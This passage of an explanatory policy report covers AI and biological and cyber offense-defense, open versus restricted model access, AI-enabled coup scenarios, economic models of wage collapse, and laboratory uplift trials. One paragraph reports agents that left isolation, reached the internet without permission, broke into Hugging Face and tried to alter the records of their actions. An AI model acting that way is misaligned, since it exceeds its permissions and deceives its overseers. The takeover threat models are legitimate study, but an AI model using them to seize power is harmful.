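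If cases doubled every ten days instead, there would be only about 1,000 after 100 days. Defences that slow any epidemic are attractive for this reason, and they would help even against one that nobody has identified yet. Amodei's list includes better protective equipment and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that could disinfect the air in occupied rooms. Clean air comes closest to a lasting defence in biology, since it would work against many airborne pathogens at once. But the equipment would have to be installed in a great many buildings before an outbreak, and it would not stop pathogens that spread by other routes.

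Amodei would add monitoring to catch outbreaks early, vaccines that scientists can quickly adapt to a new virus, and treatments for the most likely biological agents. Bengio and colleagues list older measures too, such as contact tracing, quarantine and stockpiles of medicines. They found little concrete evidence of how well any of these would work against AI-related threats. They note that each company or government tends to invest too little in resilience because the benefits are spread so widely.

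In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) discuss a distributed system of rapid countermeasures that a country could prepare in advance. All three have ties to Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory. They doubt that such a system would be enough, partly because governments have been deeply reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never materialise. They say they have found no satisfactory answer to "extreme democratization", their term for widespread access to the ability to create potent threats.

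Some people hope to change the balance by developing protective technology faster than dangerous technology. The forum post *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* traces this goal to the "defensive acceleration" agenda of Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and says that OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme has the same goal.

Amodei accepts that technology might one day favour defenders in biology. Until then, he expects much of the damage from an attack to occur before any response can work, so he would rely mainly on prevention, including safeguards on AI models. His company sells access to a closed model and benefits from that conclusion, but this does not weaken his argument about speed.

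### How firm the evidence is

Bengio and colleagues could not say in February 2026 whether AI helps cyberattackers or defenders more. They point out that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools, but no standard method exists for assuring the quality of AI tools. Attackers can manage without that assurance. The think tank CNAS (2025) similarly argues that unreliable AI favours attackers, who can better tolerate failures and collateral damage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for each side from the literature. These arguments may differ in strength, but the even count suggests that argument alone won't settle the question.

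*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports a contest between AI agents that attacked opponents' systems while defending their own. When a defence counted as successful only if the system's services kept running, attackers' and defenders' success rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This counts against the view that attackers always win, though the contest could have missed a small difference. It also did not include businesses that take months to install an update.

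The best real-world data come from a case where access to AI was unequal. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied large US firms that had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Compared with Chinese and Russian firms, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they repaired them as quickly as before. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change, so the extra disclosures did not visibly help attackers or reduce attacks. Mosk could not see whether customers installed the fixes.

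Any conclusion about cyberattacks may also soon be out of date. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks without human help. According to Mosk, the UK's AI Security Institute later tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network with no active defenders, and the model completed every step in three of ten attempts.

*Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio of the research organisation RAND and colleagues, suggests that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it, according to Bengio and colleagues. In 2026, after five workshops with experts, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini were still setting out a research agenda on the question in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*. Nobody can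 safely test AI-assisted attackers against AI-assisted defenders with a live pathogen. The case that biology favours attack therefore rests mainly on how epidemics spread, which epidemiologists understand well, and hardly at all on measurements of how much AI helps either side.

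## The opposing argument: that restricted access is more dangerous

If defenders can't keep up with an engineered virus, the obvious response is to keep the strongest AI away from most people, but a few companies, governments and armed forces would still have it. Many critics of restriction fear those few more than they fear a lone attacker using AI. They make four independent arguments.

### Seizing power with few helpers

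A would-be dictator needs the help of soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by doing their work. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could secretly make AI systems loyal to itself before an army adopts them. A small group with AI that nobody else can use could have it plan a takeover and hack opponents. Restricting access makes that kind of monopoly more likely.

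Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Davidson, argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that existing checks on power work only while nobody is far cleverer and faster than everyone else. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

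Even a short delay in access might then matter a great deal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about four months behind closed ones. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over all AI research, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress could be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A group still four months behind would then lack advances that take 40 months at today's pace. This complicates the plan to give defenders new models first, because somebody has to decide who counts as a defender.

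No one has yet carried out a coup with AI, so the argument is an inference from what past coups have needed. Chan and colleagues call the possibility uncertain. AI may become superhuman at hacking or mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people time to respond.

### Many holders

If the danger is a monopoly on superhuman AI, the natural remedy is to have many holders who can stop one another. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence* that everyone should have a superhuman AI that serves their own goals. He contrasted this with a plan he attributed to others in the industry, in which a central AI does all the valuable work and people live on an allowance.

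In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) makes a more careful case, arguing that democracy does best where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects either constant danger or a strongman who offers protection and then stays in power. He therefore would not rely on widespread access to AI alone to create a balance of power. His "defensive acceleration" agenda also requires protective technology to work without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge.

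A subscription gives its holder little power to resist, though, since the AI's owner has far more computers and can close the account on the day of the coup. With open weights, the owner couldn't cut off access this way but would still have far more computers. A real balance of power would depend mostly on rival companies, other governments, courts, legislatures and newspapers having strong AI of their own.

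Amodei doubts that a balance of power would hold. His argument is about whether AI systems could stop others that turned against people, but it also applies to human rivals who rely on AI. People differ enormously, but AI companies use much the same training methods. Training may also be so expensive that all systems derive from a few base models, so they could all fail in the same way. If a technology favours the attacker, good AI may be unable to stop even a few harmful systems.

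Invented numbers can illustrate both points. Suppose an attempted takeover succeeds only if every other holder fails to resist it, and each fails half the time. The third column adds a 5% chance of a shared flaw that disables all of them at once. In the last column, each holder has a 1% chance per decade of releasing a weapon that nobody can stop.

| Other holders | Takeover succeeds, no shared flaw | Takeover succeeds, possible shared flaw | Someone releases the weapon within ten years |
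|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | Almost never | 5.0% | 63% |

The takeover figures are per attempt, so they can't be compared directly with the last column. Going from one holder to ten makes a takeover much harder in either case. Going from ten to 100 adds almost no protection if the AIs share a flaw, and it makes the weapon far more likely. Amodei's replies therefore don't refute the case for several holders, but they weaken the case for giving everyone the same AI.

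In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that letting only a few developers build AI is more dangerous, because a flaw in one model will affect every product that depends on it. They compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. They recommend a greater variety of models. Releasing a model openly would not provide that variety if everyone used copies of the same one.

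### Defenders, researchers and poorer countries

In July 2026, while Washington was debating a ban on open-weight models, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia led an open letter defending them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that open models improve safety and cybersecurity, spread innovation and let countries control their own AI (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI signed later, Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 companies and organisations, and Washington decided against the ban.

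Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if only a few companies can develop the best models, only their employees can do the safety research that requires studying those models closely. Countries also worry about dependence, because a country that rents its AI from a provider could lose it in a dispute. Three providers handle about 88% of the AI that US businesses build into their own software, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Reflection.

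Mozilla gives examples of people a commercial service might never have reached. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers can diagnose problems in cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a connection. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and released its weights, data and code.

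These are good reasons to keep open models legal, but none of the three models is superhuman in the strong sense. A ban on only the most capable future models would not affect the cassava farmers. The argument about defence is harder to dismiss, because a defender may need a model as good as the attacker's. But the firms in Mosk's study got Mythos Preview through restricted early access.

### Gatekeepers' errors and interests

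Restriction works only if the few who control the AI can keep it safe. But the open-weights letter argues that outsiders can breach or misuse closed models, and may not notice when one fails (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

Chan and colleagues describe a failure of this sort. OpenAI was running about 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tests, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. They set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. The agents were internal to OpenAI, so no limit on customers' access would have prevented the failure.

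Official bodies can also be wrong for years. Buterin complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air. He also thinks government-funded research may have caused the pandemic, a disputed claim. He expects any AI safety law to exempt the government's armed forces, although he thinks they are the most likely to cause a disaster with superhuman AI.

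Both sides also have a financial interest in the outcome. Companies that sell closed models would gain from a ban on their cheapest competitors, and Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run. Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that the industry's two camps are heading for the same future. These interests don't show which side is right, but they are a reason to have outsiders check what any gatekeeper does.

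### Slow organisations and the neglected defence

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject the assumption, shared by many AI executives and their strongest critics, that AI's abilities will determine what happens to society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they would ask how to make the trials faster. They are founding a research organisation, STABL, to study such bottlenecks.

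They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want society to prepare for that. They see training AI to behave well as only one defence among many, and resilience as the most neglected.

Kapoor and colleagues' claim that organisations adopt AI slowly is more reassuring about jobs than about weapons. A hospital may need years to reorganise around a new tool, but a criminal can start using one without going through procurement. Slow organisations are also why so many software fixes go uninstalled. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, defenders could lag behind attackers for years, which makes resilience more urgent and harder to build.

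In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor group the practical measures roughly as follows:

- **Society in general:** protect the free press and fair labour markets, which help a country through many kinds of shock.
- **Knowledge and skills:** hire more technical experts into government, fund research on AI risks and make developers disclose more.
- **Direct defences:** build early-warning systems, encourage software makers to use AI for defence, require reports of incidents and protect whistleblowers.
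- **Competition:** allow open models, make AI widely available to defenders and have several regulators instead of one.

They expect the first three groups to help, whatever happens with AI. They recommend the competition measures only cautiously, because these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

Some opponents of restricted access rely on controls over dangerous materials and equipment to prevent bioterrorism. These controls work the same way whether a terrorist learned from a chatbot or a library. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 in which air filters have already slowed the virus and pocket devices can detect it. About 60% of people wear a mask when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months.

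Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that critical infrastructure in the United States is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue that society can no longer reliably absorb technological shocks, and that people find destructive uses for a new technology more easily than constructive ones. If they are right, better equipment won't be enough, because the institutions that have to use it have weakened.

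### Which disaster to fear more

The more careful people on each side accept that both wide and restricted access are dangerous. Bostrom admits that his surveillance system could protect despots, and Buterin fears catastrophe wherever attack is easy. They disagree about which of these unlikely but extreme outcomes is the larger risk. People who think AI will soon enable a novice to start a pandemic tend to accept gatekeepers, while those who think it will give its first owner power over everyone else have reason to fear them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the second belief the "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first owner of superhuman AI could easily disable its opponents' defences and then stay in control.

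The disasters also differ in how long they might last. A pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave the survivors free to rebuild. A dictatorship run by obedient machines might never end, because mutinies and defections depend on people refusing orders. But a mistaken decision to release a model's weights can also be permanent, because nobody can recall them, whereas a government can relax a restriction later if it is still willing to.

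Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can settle this by estimating probabilities, because there is no set of similar past events to count and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They object to governments restricting freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they prefer policies that do no harm even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Installing air filters meets that standard more easily than banning open weights or releasing a superhuman model.

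### Between open and closed

Few people want everything open or everything closed. Zuckerberg wrote in his letter that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. One compromise is to let everyone use AI for nearly everything but restrict a few abilities, such as designing pathogens. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of some versions of this compromise, including removing dangerous knowledge from models, because they leave control with the developer. Restricting abilities would also do little to prevent a coup if the developer kept an unrestricted version for itself.

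If Buterin decided that making people legally liable for harm was not enough, he would require large industrial AI computers to receive weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, to keep running. The signatures would work for every one of these computers or for none, so no government could exempt its own. In an emergency, the bodies could withhold them to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Consumer hardware would not need the signatures.

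Access could also go to many holders, but far fewer than a billion. A hundred rival institutions might be enough to check a coup, while the risk of misuse is most alarming when millions of people have access. If 1,000 institutions each let 100 people use an unrestricted model, and these people were as willing and as successful as the billion users in the simple model of misuse, the ten-year chance of an attack would fall from over 99.9% to about 0.1%. If they succeeded as often as the experts, it would be about 5%. But somebody would have to choose the institutions, and a government determined to stay in power would leave out the newspapers and the opposition.

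## Economic models of expertise that everyone can buy

An accountant will lose income if clients can buy the same advice from a machine for less. Economists usually study this kind of change by dividing jobs into tasks. A machine replaces people in the tasks it does more cheaply. It also raises the value of the tasks that only people can do, because customers need both kinds of task.

### When analysis costs $2

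Suppose a report on the condition of an old house takes one hour of analysis and one hour of hands-on inspection, each billed at $50, so the report costs $100. Then an AI that anyone can use does the analysis for $2. An analyst who still charges $50 will lose every client to someone who charges $3. Nobody can charge much more than $2 because the analysis is no longer scarce, even though it is as useful as before.

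The number of people who can inspect houses determines what happens to the other $48. Suppose 50 analysts and 50 inspectors together produce 50 reports an hour. If inspectors take years to train, output will stay at 50 reports an hour. Customers who were willing to pay $100 will keep bidding that much, and the price of an inspector's hour will rise to $98.

If the analysts can retrain quickly, 100 inspectors will produce 100 reports an hour, and the price must fall to attract twice as many buyers. At $70 a report, each inspector earns $68, which is more than anyone earned before. At $40, each earns $38, and the workers make less than before even though their productivity has doubled.

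Later, a robot learns to do the inspection for $10. The report now costs about $12, and a human inspector can't charge much more than $10 an hour. Customers save $88, which especially helps people who could never afford a report before. But low prices help most if you have another source of income, and a former inspector who needs a report once every ten years can't live on the saving.

### Wages as the last tasks disappear

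In a whole economy, displaced workers look for other jobs, and customers spend the money they save on other things. Korinek and Suh model this process in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), up to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while capital (machines, buildings and computers) can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. More of one task can't easily make up for less of another, so a shortage of one holds back total output, as inspection did in the example.

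Labour stays scarce, and earns more than an equivalent unit of capital, as long as

Φ < K / (K + L)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labour. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has a fixed stock of capital ten times as large as its labour. The table applies their formulas to that example, counting output and wages before any automation as 1.

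| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Over 99% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, automation helps workers by freeing them for the tasks that limit output. Once machines do a little over 80% of tasks, too many displaced people compete for the few that remain. Wages then fall by about 85%, even though machines still can't do 9% of the tasks. Wages peak shortly before they collapse, so good wages today are weak evidence that they won't collapse later.

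In reality, investors would build more machines, which would make people scarce again. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With their illustrative numbers, if the tasks left to people shrink by 1% a year, wages eventually grow by 2% a year. Faster automation raises wage growth up to a rate of 9%, when wages grow by 18% a year. At a rate of 15%, wages grow by only 6%, and above 18% investment can't keep up and wages collapse. These thresholds depend on guesses about saving and the productivity of capital, so the real ones could be different. But the model shows that the same technology can raise or lower wages depending on how quickly it automates work.

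Those cases assume that some tasks always remain for people. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse however much anyone invests. In one simulation, machines learn every task within five years, and wages collapse after about three. In a gentler scenario, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of harder tasks. Wages still collapse, but they start to recover in about the ninth year as investment catches up.

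Amadori and colleagues describe the common reply that rapid growth will create new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs recombine old basic tasks. Someone who writes instructions for an AI, for example, must define a goal, read the result and decide whether to try again. If machines can do each part, they can do the new job. This argument is convincing only if machines can do every part and customers don't mind who does it. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, for people.

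Natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When land or minerals account for 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario. Automated research, by contrast, could bring rapid progress that raises wages again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh did not model the two effects together, so we can't tell from their work which would be stronger.

### The price of replacing a worker

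Wages could collapse without falling to zero. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what people would earn if AI could do all valuable work and computing power kept growing without limit. (Restrepo, a Yale economist, sits on an advisory council for Anthropic.) He concludes that a worker would earn at most the value of the computing needed to replace them. If an hour of bookkeeping took $15 of computing, an employer would pay a bookkeeper up to $15 an hour, because hiring one would free the computers for other work.

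In the simplest version of his model, total output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the available computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit. Workers earn A × H in total, so their share of income is H / (Q + H). When Q equals H, they get half. When Q is 99 times H, they get 1%, although they can buy exactly as much as before.

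That could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ calculations per second for all the world's computers and at least 10¹⁵ for one human brain. Eight billion brains would then have about 8,000 times the capacity of the computers. But the estimate for computers dates from 2023, and AI may need fewer calculations than a brain to do the same work.

People might keep doing some kinds of work. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and live performance. Growth requires ever more bottleneck work, so AI eventually takes part in all of it. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, and people may keep some of that. Their pay still could not rise above the cost of automating the work, because someone would then automate it. The priests in Korinek and Suh's model do better only because society refuses to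 replace them at any price. Restrepo doubts that people would often refuse, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch".

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because they could otherwise set up an AI-free zone and produce what they used to. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's results because Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing power at all. In the table above, wages likewise end at 1.0, their level before any automation, after falling from nearly 7. Wages could therefore still fall steeply from today's level. The guarantee covers only workers' total earnings, so particular occupations can lose, and it fails if the AI-free zone has to compete with AI for land or energy. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would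 still rise, but tenants would not receive the rents.

The pace of change also depends on what limits automation. If the main limit is computing power, machines take over gradually as it becomes more plentiful. If the limit is a lack of good algorithms, a breakthrough can automate the last task in an occupation and suddenly cut its pay. Meanwhile, people whose work AI still can't do may earn large temporary premiums.

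### Genius on demand

Even if ordinary expertise becomes cheap, the most original people might keep their advantage. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models questions at different distances, d, from something already known. Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer, and their work is worth 1 − d/q up to a distance q and nothing beyond it. Human geniuses, who are scarce, work out an exact answer from scratch, but the effort grows with the square of the distance, so their work is worth 1 − ηd². AI geniuses work the same way and are in unlimited supply, but they are less efficient, so their η is larger.

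The table uses invented values, with q = 0.4 and η = 2 for humans and 3 for AI.

| Distance from known answer | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The human genius is always best, and the lead over AI grows from 0.01 to 0.25 as the questions get harder. A sensible manager therefore gives the few human geniuses the most distant questions. Contracts and habit protect routine workers at first, but once managers can reorganise, AI replaces these workers completely unless its η is above 1/q², which is 6.25 in this example.

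The model covers who does the work but not what they earn, and it assumes that AI is free to use. AI adds little on very easy questions, so even a small charge could leave those questions to people. Agrawal and colleagues add that AI might be more valuable as a partner for workers than as an independent genius. In a later essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Agrawal and Gans predict a "genius supply shock" and say that society will probably adapt to it too slowly. With slow adaptation, routine workers might keep their jobs longer than they would if only the technology mattered.

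### Why equal access is not equal income

If every surveyor can buy the same $2 AI analysis, none of them can charge extra for it. Customers will choose between them for other reasons, and a surveyor with 5,000 past clients or private records of every house in the district will have an advantage. The owners of land, electricity and computers will also keep earning, because everyone still needs what they own.

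Money would also become more useful. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) point out that rich people now find talent hard to buy because it is rare and hard to recognise, and because talented people often prefer their own projects. With superhuman AI, an investor could copy an AI that is a brilliant researcher at will and set it to work on anything, or run hundreds of AI-staffed start-ups without finding any human founders. Drago and Laine fear that people's place in society would come to depend on what their families owned when AI arrived.

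They also expect AI companies to collect rent from the whole economy, which would require weak competition. If several companies sell equally good models, or good open-weight models are free, the price of using AI will fall towards the cost of running it. Korinek and Suh find that computing hardware could earn very high returns at first, but that these would fall as investors built more of it. The supply of land is fixed, so landowners' gains could last longer than chipmakers'.

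Private data might become more valuable too. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that AI will increase the incentive to keep useful information secret. The public would then lose some of the accidental benefits it now gets from private research.

### The intelligence curse

People who lose their income could also lose influence. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then replace people layer by layer up to the top. They worry more about governments. A state funded by taxes on workers has a financial reason to build schools and fair courts, because educated people with secure property earn more, but a state funded by oil needs far fewer of its people. Many economists see this as one cause of the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty.

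Drago and Laine argue that AI would give governments everywhere the same incentives that oil wealth does. Governments would get most of their revenue from companies that make or use AI, and those companies would need few employees. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but the state would no longer profit from paying for schools. They expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the resource curse, because oil runs out and requires workers to pump it.

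But oil states vary a great deal. Drago and Laine themselves cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers' views of the threats to their power explain such differences. *Position* (2026), which uses the resource curse to argue for a tax on AI use, includes Oman among countries where most citizens live in "abject poverty", but that seems inconsistent with these figures.

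Votes can also give a government a reason to care about its citizens. Democracies spend heavily on retired people, who vote but mostly no longer work. Drago and Laine cite research that most states became less democratic after finding oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies escaped the harm. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its national fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. This is the best reply to the intelligence curse, but it works only while elections control governments, and an AI-enabled coup could end that control.

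*AI and the Economy* (2026) makes the more hopeful argument that growth will enlarge the tax base and let governments provide more services without raising tax rates. Drago and Laine would agree that the money will exist, but they doubt that those who control it will want to share it. In a forum discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one commenter was less worried about jobs because they thought AI able to run the whole economy would probably escape human control first.

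### Remedies and their assumptions

Each remedy relies on something staying true after AI has changed the economy.

| Remedy | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Tax capital in general | Investors keep building despite the tax |
| Tax land and other fixed resources | Much of the gain goes to their owners |
| Tax tokens or computing | Users can't easily switch to untaxed AI |
| Tax consumption | People still consume most of the output |
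| Shared ownership | The assets keep earning, and the public acquires them early |
| Direct payments | The state can raise the money and wants to keep paying |
| Slower automation | Competitors at home and abroad accept the same limits |
| Collective bargaining over data | AI developers still need new human work |

Taxing capital to offset a shift in income from workers to owners could hurt workers while they still have tasks to do. In Korinek and Suh's model, investment keeps wages up during that period, and the tax could discourage it. Taxing land avoids this problem because it doesn't reduce the supply of land. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would also tax AI that provides a final service, such as entertainment, differently from AI that a company uses to produce other things. A flat tax on tokens would apply to both, and it would be hard to collect from someone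 running an open-weight model at home.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood suggest that consumption taxes could become a main source of revenue once AI displaces labour. AI systems might later use much of what the economy produces, in which case taxes on human consumption might raise too little. The economists compare taxing such systems to deciding how much of a growing stock to harvest, since taking more now leaves less to grow.

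Shared ownership would give people an income without a job. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the returns. If Korinek and Suh are right that unusually high returns to computing will fade, a fund that also owned land and ordinary companies would be safer.

Direct payments become easier to afford as output grows. Giving everyone a quarter of today's output per person would cost 25% of output now, but about 6% if output quadrupled. Drago and Laine doubt growth will come soon enough for indebted governments, and they expect countries that tax AI heavily to fall behind their rivals. If they are right about incentives, payments that depend on the government's goodwill are also the easiest to cut.

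Slowing automation would protect wages directly. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, it reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy produces a very small fraction of what it could have.

Some people would rather distribute access to AI than money. An open letter, *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, calls for making AI available to everyone to prevent a few owners from undermining human rights. Drago and Laine also want ordinary people to have AI, along with stronger democratic institutions and better protection against AI catastrophes. Such protection would weaken the security case for centralising control. But access alone would not restore the inspector's income, because the customers would have the same AI.

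Countries without large AI companies would have fewer options. They could tax their own land and consumption, but most of the profits from the AI that replaced their workers might be taxable only abroad. Drago and Laine think richer states would find it politically difficult to extend a basic income to foreigners.

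## Controlled trials in biology

The simple model of misuse assumed that a novice with AI succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Researchers can't measure the real rate, so they test whether AI helps people with harmless work that needs some of the same skills. The results so far look contradictory. AI makes novices several times better at solving biology problems on a computer, but it has hardly helped them complete laboratory tasks.

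### What an uplift trial compares

Most uplift trials compare people who can use AI and the internet with people who have only the internet, because a would-be attacker already has search engines and videos. If 30 of 100 people finish a task with AI and 28 of 100 finish it without, AI made the difference for only about two of the 30.

Researchers often report a risk ratio, which is the share of people who succeed with AI divided by the share who succeed without it. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. A ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, so we also need the success rates to judge how much AI helped.

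The task has to be moderately difficult. If nearly everyone in the internet group finishes, AI has no room to help, and if almost nobody finishes in either group, luck decides the result. A pilot study at Los Alamos, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ran into the first problem. It gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a common three-day exercise. Three of the five with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

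The exercise was too easy for the control group, partly because experts had helped volunteers who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies will rarely be large enough for conventional statistics and should concentrate on observing how AI helps or misleads people. An earlier version of their chatbot, for example, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

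### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public trial had the opposite problem. In the summer of 2025 the research nonprofit Active Site put 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks, an experiment described by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

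Most participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, though few had much practical experience. The researchers gave 76 of them ordinary internet access and the other 77 the same access plus the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial tested what they could do rather than what a normal customer could get from them.

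Participants worked alone on five tasks, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the tasks, called "core" tasks, used low-risk materials to imitate the main stages of making a virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and materials themselves. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The completion rates for each task come from Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

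| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Core task A | 69% | 55% |
| Core task B | 16% | 18% |
| Core task C | 18% | 12% |
| Extension task | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. Task A came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI finished it, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference was significant. But when researchers make several comparisons, one may be significant by chance.

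### What nine successes can rule out

If two more people in the AI group had finished all three core tasks, that group would have had the higher completion rate. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances of finishing by about three-quarters or more than doubling them.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. The experts and superforecasters whom Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected 12% and 27%. Both predictions imply a risk ratio slightly above 2, which is inside the trial's confidence interval, so the trial did not rule out that AI doubles a novice's chances of finishing.

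The trial did refute the idea that AI would get a large share of novices through the whole workflow in eight weeks. A rough calculation from the counts puts the true effect of AI on the completion rate between a fall of ten percentage points and a rise of seven. The forecasters had expected a rise of 15 points, and the planners a rise of nearly 22.

Hong and colleagues also calculated the trial's chance of detecting a real effect. With so few successes, it would have had only a 36% chance if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

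The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical analysis that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also led at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent wins, because people can reach a later step only through the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead.

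A ratio of 1.42 is small next to the effect of having a billion users. If the internet alone gave a 1% chance of an attack within ten years, multiplying every attempt's chance of success by 1.42 would raise the chance of an attack to about 1.4%. Small gains could compound, however. If AI made each of ten independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all ten would be about 33 times as likely. There was no sign of compounding in the trial, where the estimate for all three core tasks together was 1.32, but the range for that estimate was wide (0.69 to 2.35).

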